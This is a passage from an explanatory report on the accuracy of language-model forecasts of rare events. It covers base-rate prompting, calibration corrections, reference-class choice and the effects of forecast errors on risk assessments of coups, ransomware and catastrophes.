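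A second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts significantly improved accuracy. Forecasts averaged only 38.4% with the two base-rate prompts combined, but the Brier score improved by just 0.004.

The only significant result was again harmful. Superforecasters wrote a prompt that asks the model to think of two or three related statements and say how the odds would change if each were true. This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023, and forecasts made with it averaged 50%. Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities after working through scenarios, but the models may simply have had trouble with the odds format.

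### What bot makers tell their models

In the second quarter of 2025, the in-house bots in the Metaculus tournament had to write the outcome if nothing changed, then one scenario leading to "no" and one leading to "yes". The prompt also included a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The bot running o3 came second and the one running GPT-4o came 82nd, so the shared prompt was not enough to make a weak model forecast well. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of this prompt with and without the reminder, which would show whether the reminder helps.

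The reminder to give the status quo extra weight should lower forecasts of coups and new wars, because in those cases the status quo is that nothing happens. But it raises the forecast that violence already under way, such as a war that has lasted two years, will continue. "Extra weight" is also too vague to correct a small probability, since a model could follow the advice and answer either 1% or 8%.

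That quarter's winner, a bot by the developer Panshul42, wrote one report on historical rates (the outside view) and another on the circumstances of the case (the inside view). Five runs of three different models then made the forecasts. The bot also had a more elaborate search than the in-house bots, so its win can't be attributed to the separate reports. Metaculus concluded at the time that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt, but after the fall 2025 tournament it reported that the steps around the model made a much larger difference once everyone was using frontier models.

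More recent prompts differ in how much weight they give base rates. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tell their agents to form an outside view first, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story does not dominate. This comes closest to an instruction against the salience effect, but their experiments compare models, tools and memory, not prompts. One of the prompts that Bosse and colleagues used recommends nearly the opposite for unusual events, putting more weight on the inside view because a good base rate can be hard to find. That is sensible for an event with no precedent, but it might also lead a model to treat every coup as unique and ignore hundreds of earlier ones.

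The prompt in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) has the model give a base probability, then multiply the odds by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. Starting from 2%, a factor of 3 gives 5.8%, and two such factors give 15.5%. The reasoning is easy to check, but the result depends on the evidence being independent. If two articles repeat the same rumour about a coup, the second factor raises the forecast from 5.8% to 15.5% without any new evidence.

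### Newer models and historical data

Murphy told an agent in its prompt how often each type of data question on *ForecastBench* had resolved "yes", rather than asking it to recall the base rates. This had a negligible effect, apparently because the agent found better data through its own searches. The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, so a weak base-rate effect is not limited to the older models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested.

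Murphy also tried using Bayes' rule to update the forecasts. A model rated, from 0 to 10, how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen, and then how typical they would be if it were not. Murphy then used the ratio of the two ratings to update the odds. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier score of 0.117, much worse than the 0.088 achieved when the model simply wrote a new estimate after each search. The best version gave each update only 35% of its calculated weight, and Murphy had chosen this weight on the same questions, which gave that version an advantage.

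Historical data can still be useful when a program does the counting. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compared several forecasting methods on 16 sets of *ForecastBench* questions. One method used how often a data series had risen over past periods of the same length. It scored 0.1841 on average (lower is better), almost the same as the 0.1839 of the best system, which chose a method for each question. An imitation of the *AIA Forecaster*, with several specialised agents and a supervisor, scored 0.2054. On the 200 conflict questions in one set, the historical method scored 0.111 and the imitation 0.154.

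Every method in this comparison is a fixed program, including those that imitate agents searching and reasoning, so the results are only weak evidence that a language model should reason less. They show that simple historical frequencies are hard to beat on questions about data series, but Wang does not report results for rare events separately.

### Which past cases count as similar

A base-rate prompt helps only if the model counts the right cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) discusses a 1949 passage in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach noted that one event belongs to many reference classes, which give different probabilities. He called this the problem of the reference class. A prompt that asks about "similar events" leaves the model to choose the class.

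Suppose a model is asked whether a certain country will have a successful coup this year. If it bases its estimate on past coup attempts, it will find that about half succeeded and start from 50%, whereas it would start from 2% if it counted all country-years. Using attempts is an easy mistake to make because they are better documented than years without one. A base-rate prompt would then make the exaggeration worse by encouraging the model to rely on a frequency that already reflects reporting bias.

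A reference class can also be too broad. For example, the rate of coup attempts across all countries is about a quarter of the rate for countries under military rule.

Murphy includes a forecast in which the agent changed its reference class. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The agent first gave 5%, because attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate below 1%. It raised the forecast to 65% after reading about the order and finding that Google Maps had changed its label. It finally submitted 28% because the site used static map images, which it estimated take one to three years to update. The name did not appear in time. Failed renamings were a poor comparison once a government had ordered the change. Static websites were probably a better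 one, but the agent could identify that class only after learning how the site worked.

Asking for several reference classes does not solve the problem, because the model must still weight them. The prompt that asked for them in the 38-prompt experiment had no clear effect. A user who knows the subject can instead name the reference class in the prompt and supply the count.

### Why one finding allows many corrections

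The other approach is to adjust the forecast afterwards. In the first Metaculus tournament, events to which the bot team gave 29% happened 12% of the time. Suppose someone wants to use this finding to correct later forecasts. A common method, Platt scaling, calculates

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

and chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. The log-odds of 29% are −0.90 and those of 12% are −1.99. Subtracting 1.10 turns the first into the second, and so does multiplying by 2.23. Subtraction undoes an upward bias, while multiplication undoes compression.

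At 5%, where the log-odds are −2.94, the subtraction rule gives −4.04, or 1.7%, while the multiplication rule gives −6.57, or 0.14%, a twelfth as much. A third rule, which multiplies by 0.465 and then subtracts 1.576, also fits the finding but leaves 5% unchanged.

| Original forecast | Subtract 1.10 | Multiply by 2.23 | Multiply by 0.465, subtract 1.576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
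| 10% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.14% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.02% | 3.3% |

Data from the middle of the scale therefore cannot determine the correction for rare events. More such data would narrow the range of possible corrections, but a small error in b has a larger effect on forecasts farther from the middle. If the bots' other forecasts showed that b was between 0.7 and 1.3, a forecast of 1% could become anything from 0.1% to 1%.

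Platt scaling also assumes that the log-odds of the forecast and of the true probability have a linear relationship, but it may be curved. In the Bayesian sampler with 46 cases, an event with a true probability of 2% gets a forecast of 4%, and one with a true probability of 0.1% gets 2.2%. Subtracting 0.71 from the log-odds corrects the first forecast to 2% but lowers the second only to 1.1%, still eleven times the true probability. If a bot raises every forecast below 3% to 3%, no formula can recover the original differences between those forecasts.

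Subtraction also makes the corrected forecast depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that a president will leave office this year and, in a separate question, a 95% chance that the president will stay. Subtracting 1.10 from the log-odds of each forecast gives a 1.7% chance of leaving and an 86% chance of staying, which no longer add up to 100%. Multiplying the log-odds by a constant keeps the total at 100%. Subtraction is appropriate only if the model leans toward "yes" however the question is phrased, in which case the original forecasts would normally have added up to more than 100%.

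The only reliable way to choose a correction for rare events is to check many forecasts of such events against their outcomes, which takes hundreds of questions.

### Corrections applied to new questions

The *AIA Forecaster* report found in 2025 that Platt scaling significantly improved accuracy. The correction multiplies the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. Most of the improvement came from forecasts around the middle of the scale. The same rule also turns 5% into 0.6%, and the overall score barely tests whether such a large change is justified.

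Later attempts were less successful. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same multiplier to GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions, which worsened the Brier score by 1.7%. Reducing every probability by about 5% of its value improved the score by only 1.2%. Murphy found no clear benefit from Platt scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the method had slightly improved forecasts by an older model, Kimi K2.5, in preliminary tests.

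Wang fitted a correction to questions from 2024 and applied it to questions from 2025. The Brier score worsened from 0.1846 to 0.1882. Fitting a separate correction for each source of questions worsened it further, to 0.2004, probably because each source had few questions. A correction fitted to one mix of questions may therefore not carry over to another, even when the forecasting system stays the same.

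Yuan and colleagues had more success by comparing forecasts of related events. For each question, a model wrote the opposite question, a series of stricter and looser versions and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 forecast them all separately. A smaller model, trained on past outcomes, then revised the forecasts after reading them and the reasoning. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90%.

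Most of the benefit depended on the reasoning, since the improvement was only 2.7% when the smaller model saw just the questions and the numbers. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question improved the score by 6.6%, and the difference between that and the full method could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Yuan and colleagues do not report results for small probabilities. Consistent forecasts can also be wrong, for example if they give every coup twice the correct probability and lower the probability of no coup to match.

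The published figures suggest that GPT-5.1's errors on these generated questions were more like compression than upward bias. The effect of the 5% reduction on the squared errors implies that the probabilities of the alternatives added up to about 1.28 on average, when they should add up to 1. The probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to about 1.03. A strong upward bias would raise both sums well above 1, whereas compression would raise only the first, because it leaves the sum for an event and its opposite unchanged.

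Multiplying the log-odds should reduce compression, but it made the scores worse. One likely reason is that the forecasts were noisy. The probabilities for an event and its opposite typically summed to about 22 points above or below 1, and multiplication amplifies such random errors along with the useful differences between forecasts. The multiplier may also have been too large for this model.

### When a forecast is already too low

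A correction that lowers every small probability worsens forecasts that are already too low. In the invented example about strikes on Venezuela, the chance of any strike was 17%, but an agent that considered only an invasion answered 2%. Subtracting 1.10 from the log-odds of that answer lowers it to 0.7%. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.23 instead lowers it to 0.02%, about a thousandth of the actual chance.

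A base-rate prompt might not help this agent either. If it looks up how often the United States has invaded countries in the region, it will find a low number and become more confident in its answer. To find the right base rate, it first has to recognise that one drone strike on an empty dock would count.

The direction of the error can also change with the prompt. GPT-4o predicted far too many escalations when given only a country's name, and almost none when given conflict data. A correction fitted to the first set of answers would make the missed escalations in the second look even less likely. The correction has to be fitted to forecasts from the same system, given the same kind of information.

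A uniform correction also cannot remove a salience effect. In the earlier example, a dull event and a dramatic event each have a 2% chance but get forecasts of 3% and 6%. Subtracting 0.42 from the log-odds of both forecasts corrects the dull one but leaves the dramatic one at 4%. Correcting both requires a separate rule for dramatic events, a way to decide which events are dramatic, and enough outcomes of each kind to fit the two rules.

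## What the errors do to risk assessment

If a forecast puts the chance of a coup at 6% when the true chance is 2%, the harm depends on whether the person using it adds it to other forecasts, compares it with a threshold for action, or multiplies it by further probabilities.

### Who uses model forecasts for risk

Governments have published more about trials and proposals than about routine use. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned a study of whether AI could improve geopolitical forecasting, according to Canny Comms, the contractor that led it. The American think tank SCSP proposed in *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) that analysts treat model outputs as data points to compare with one another, not as finished intelligence. Private firms already offer such tools. Redpoint Advisors, an American intelligence firm, launched one called Rift in late October 2026 that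 rates a country's risk of conflict and protests, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026). Rift uses AI, but not necessarily a language model.

An incident in spring 2026 supports SCSP's advice. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to CNN reporting recounted in Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). The information was false. It concerned the present, but a false forecast could set off the same kind of response.

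Public evidence that insurers or humanitarian agencies base decisions on language model forecasts is hard to find. People who model the risks of AI have published much more on the subject. They often get their numbers from a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, learn what the others think and then revise. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that language models could replace or supplement the human experts, because few people know both AI and the field at risk, and their time is expensive.

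### Ransomware estimates from experts and models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, gave people and language models the same scenario, in which criminals use ransomware against small businesses. They calculate the risk as

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine of the 43 security experts approached took part. They estimated how each factor would change if the criminals had AI at each of five levels of ability, from one that can solve only an easy security task to one that can solve the hardest task in a benchmark. They then discussed and revised their answers. For comparison, five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each playing a different kind of security specialist, answered once.

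The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage than the models did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten.

Moderate disagreements can produce a gap that large because the factors multiply. If three quantities are each 54% lower, their product is about a tenth as large (0.46³ ≈ 0.10). A few very high estimates also raised the experts' average, which was above the middle half of their results. If eight experts expect damage to double and one expects it to grow fiftyfold, their average estimate is more than a sevenfold increase.

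Other models gave very different answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 for $11 and Claude Opus 4.1 for $76. Fritz also worked on the original study. The table shows the median estimates for the most capable AI and the number of attacks calculated from them.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
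| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The experts expect the number of attacks to grow sixfold, while GPT-5.1 expects it to grow fourfold and Opus 4.1 expects it to grow 79-fold. The two models therefore differ from the experts in opposite directions. A user would not have learned this from reading the models' reasons, because the two models cited limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market equally often.

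Some of the disagreement came from the wording. According to the briefing, the average ransom was $550,000 and 30% of victims pay. The human experts estimated the ransom among victims who pay, as intended, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, all the simulated experts started near $550,000. The misreading makes an estimate 70% too low. The largest shortfall in the original study was also 70%, though that may be a coincidence.

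Nobody knows whether the experts' or the models' estimates are closer to the truth. The estimates assume that all the criminals have AI of a given ability and that defenders have not adapted, a situation that may never occur. Real losses would not show which are closer either, because attackers and victims keep many attacks secret and one year's damage is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates.

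Lorenz and Fritz therefore used indirect tests. They asked the models to predict how often various AI agents succeed on security benchmarks, and GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average. This is reassuring about the models' probability estimates, but not about their estimates of the number of criminals, on which they disagreed most. Agreement with experts does not prove accuracy either, because experts also disagree with each other. In an earlier study of malware, two expert panels differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0.

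The comparison matters for published risk estimates because Murray and colleagues relied on Claude alone for their other eight scenarios. They acknowledge that those totals may be too low and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The comparison does not test for a salience effect.

### A watchlist of 190 countries

Suppose an analyst watches 190 countries whose true risk of a successful coup averages 2% a year, close to the historical rate. Together they should have 190 × 0.02 = 3.8 coups a year. A model that gives every country 6% implies 11.4. Anyone who knows the historical record will see that 11.4 coups a year is far too many, even though a single forecast of 6% may look reasonable.

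The check does not require independent events, because the probabilities add up to the expected number of coups even when one coup makes another more likely. Independence affects only how much the count varies. If the risks are independent and average 2%, eleven or more coups will happen in about one year in 500.

A correct total can still hide a salience effect. Suppose every country has a 2% risk of a coup each year, but the model gives 6% to 40 countries that are often in the news and 0.9% to the other 150. The forecasts add up to 3.75 coups a year, close to the true figure of 3.8. The analyst would find the error by adding up each group separately, because the 40 countries should have 0.8 coups a year and the model's forecasts for them add up to 2.4.

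The two kinds of error also affect a fixed budget differently. If an aid agency divides its money in proportion to the forecasts, tripling every forecast leaves each country's share the same. With the salience effect in this example, the 40 well-known countries would receive 64% of the money, although they have only 21% of the risk.

### When a forecast triggers action

Many decisions depend on whether a probability is above some threshold. If preparing for a coup costs one-thirtieth of the loss it would avoid, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of a coup is above 1/30, or about 3.3%. A forecast of 6% for a country whose actual risk is 2% would therefore lead to preparing when it isn't worthwhile.

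In practice, some countries are riskier than others. Suppose 20 of the 190 countries have a risk of 8% and the other 170 have a risk of 1.3%, which keeps the average at 2%. Forecasts three times too high would be 24% and 3.9%, so the analyst would prepare in every country.

| Forecasts | Countries prepared | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20 | 20 | 48 | 28 |
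| Tripled | 190 | 190 | 114 | −76 |

The forecasts still rank the countries correctly, but the analyst would have done better to ignore them and prepare nowhere. The same error would be harmless if preparing avoided a loss of only 3, because the threshold would be 33% and no forecast would reach it.

When the possible loss is very large, understating a risk can do much more harm than overstating it. Suppose preparing costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, so that it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1%. If a model forecasts 2% and the true risk is 0.05%, someone who prepares because of the forecast spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5, wasting 0.5. If the model forecasts 0.05% and the true risk is 2%, someone who ignores the risk because of the forecast saves 1 but accepts an expected loss of 20.

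This is not a reason to prefer inflated forecasts, because the 0.1% threshold already accounts for the size of the loss. Raising the probabilities as well would count it twice. False alarms can also cause losses. If intercepting a ship has a 1% chance of starting a conflict with a loss of 1,000, the attempt adds an expected loss of 10 to the cost of the operation.

Forecasts about AI itself have tended to be too low. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a small set of famous mathematical problems) that year, but it solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence, but according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. An estimate of cyber risk that starts from a forecast of what AI will be able to do will probably be too low as well.

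### Multiplying steps

Risk models often break a disaster into steps that must all happen. If each of three steps has a 10% chance, given that the previous ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If a language model estimates 20% for each step, the result is 0.8%, which is eight times too high. Halving each probability would make the result eight times too low.

Real chains also contain likely steps, so the result depends on the kind of error. In the table, compression and upward bias are each set to turn 10% into 20%. Compression then turns 90% into 80%, while upward bias turns it into 95%.

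| Chain | True chance | With compression | With upward bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 10% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Two steps at 20% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 13% |
| One step at 10%, six at 90% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 15% |

In the last chain, compression raises the estimated probability of the unlikely step and lowers those of the six likely ones, so the errors almost cancel. The estimate for the whole chain can therefore be reasonable even when the estimates for individual steps are far off.

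Breaking a risk into steps also requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance that attackers can move through a network once they are inside it. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A forecaster can also go wrong by treating connected steps as independent. If two steps each have a 10% chance, but the second has a 50% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 5%, not the 1% that comes from multiplying 10% by 10%.

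In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online summary of the method Murray and colleagues used, one commenter preferred to ask experts for total damage directly, because they can then allow for effects that a simple product leaves out. For example, attacks may multiply once they become profitable, and victims may then improve their defences. The method's developers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. They conceded that they had not compared the two methods and said they would like to use both. Asking a language model both ways takes little extra work, and a large gap between the answers is a reason to check the steps.

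### When a ranking survives

Murray and colleagues suggest using their results to set priorities, not to measure how large the risks are. This works if the errors don't change how the risks rank against each other. Upward bias and compression don't change the ranking when a model forecasts each event with a single question, because the more likely event always gets the higher forecast. A salience effect can change it by ranking a dramatic event above a dull one that is more likely.

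Comparisons between chains of events are less reliable, because compression can reverse their order. In the table above, the two-step chain is less likely than the seven-step chain, but compression makes it look more likely.

In the ransomware estimates, Claude was close to the experts on probabilities but well below them on quantities. If the experts were right, a ranking based on Claude's estimates would also place scenarios where AI mainly attracts more attackers too low relative to scenarios where it mainly makes attacks more successful.

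Narrow ranges can also change the order. For quantities, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage without AI ranges from 100 to 3,000 and is most likely 200, for an average of 650. A model might forecast that AI will make attacks slightly worse, raising the most likely value to 220, but give a range of only 150 to 400. The average then falls to 238. Something similar happened in the study, where the calculated risk for espionage and for ransomware against large companies was lower with current AI than without it. This was partly because Claude's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, and partly because it predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers.

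A ranking of risks is not enough when a rule sets an absolute limit. The American nuclear regulator's benchmark for reactor core damage is less than one event in 10,000 reactor-years. Knowing that one reactor is safer than another does not show whether either meets it.

### Checks before the outcomes arrive

An analyst can test forecasts without waiting for outcomes by comparing their total with history, or by asking about the same event over different periods. Forecasts of 6% for a coup within one year and 10% within ten are inconsistent unless the risk falls sharply after the first year, because 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Short periods are especially useful for finding systems that never go below 2% or 3%, because a risk of 2% a year is only about 0.5% over three months.

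Forecasts over long periods need more care when the historical record is short. After five years without a coup, Laplace's rule gives a 1/7, or 14%, chance of one in the next year. Compounding this over ten years gives 79%. But as Samotsvety points out, each further quiet year is evidence that the risk is lower, and allowing for that gives 62.5%. With 39 quiet years on record, the two methods differ little, giving 22% and 20%.

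An analyst can also compare the forecast for a whole event with the sum of the forecasts for its versions, as in the Venezuelan example, but overlaps inflate the sum. Samotsvety's forecasters estimated the chance that various catastrophes would each kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. The published figures add up to 98%, which overstates the chance of at least one such catastrophe because the categories overlap. World War III has its own entry but also counts as a war, and an AI-designed biological weapon used in that war would count under three headings.

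Comparing only the war and natural pandemic forecasts with history is more informative. The group gave war 23% and natural pandemics 22%, so the chance of at least one is 40% if they are independent. Its members counted two world wars and four pandemics in about a century, which implies 46%. By that standard, these human forecasts are not exaggerated, though a different definition of a large war would change the count.

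Running the same question on several models is more useful than giving one model several roles. In the ransomware exercise, after the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's answers, the answers from different experts on the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average. Answers from the same expert on different models still differed by 4.4 points. The shared answer can also be wrong. One simulated expert on Opus 4.1 had read the ransom question correctly and answered $575,000, but lowered this to $275,000 after learning that the others had answered much lower.

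### Events without a base rate

None of these checks can establish the right probability for an event that has never happened. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

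Even 80 years without such an epidemic would hardly distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, because the chance of a quiet period that long is 79% at the lower risk and 30% at the higher. The higher figure also applies to a world with more capable AI, and those years provide no information about such a world. A language model that answered 5% might be exaggerating, but no historical count could prove that it was.

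Laplace's rule does not solve the problem, because it gives an annual probability of 1.2% after 80 years without an event and 0.3% after 300, and the data don't determine when to start counting. Multiplying a historical rate can fail too. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If no such attack has happened, the historical rate is zero, and so is any multiple of it.

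Analysts can still look for parts of the event that have a history. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* draws on past cases and separates attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It identifies the main bottleneck for worms like WannaCry and NotPetya as the rare software exploits that let them spread without user action.

The remaining uncertainty can be very large, as Samotsvety's estimate for solar storms shows. The group's preferred estimates of the chance of a storm as strong as the one in 1859 range from about 4% to 11% per decade, depending on the method. No solar storm has ever killed a million people, and the group thought the chance that a storm of that strength would do so was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. The resulting estimate for a storm that kills a million people ranges from 0.00066% to 0.71% per decade, and nearly all of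 that thousandfold spread comes from uncertainty about the death toll.
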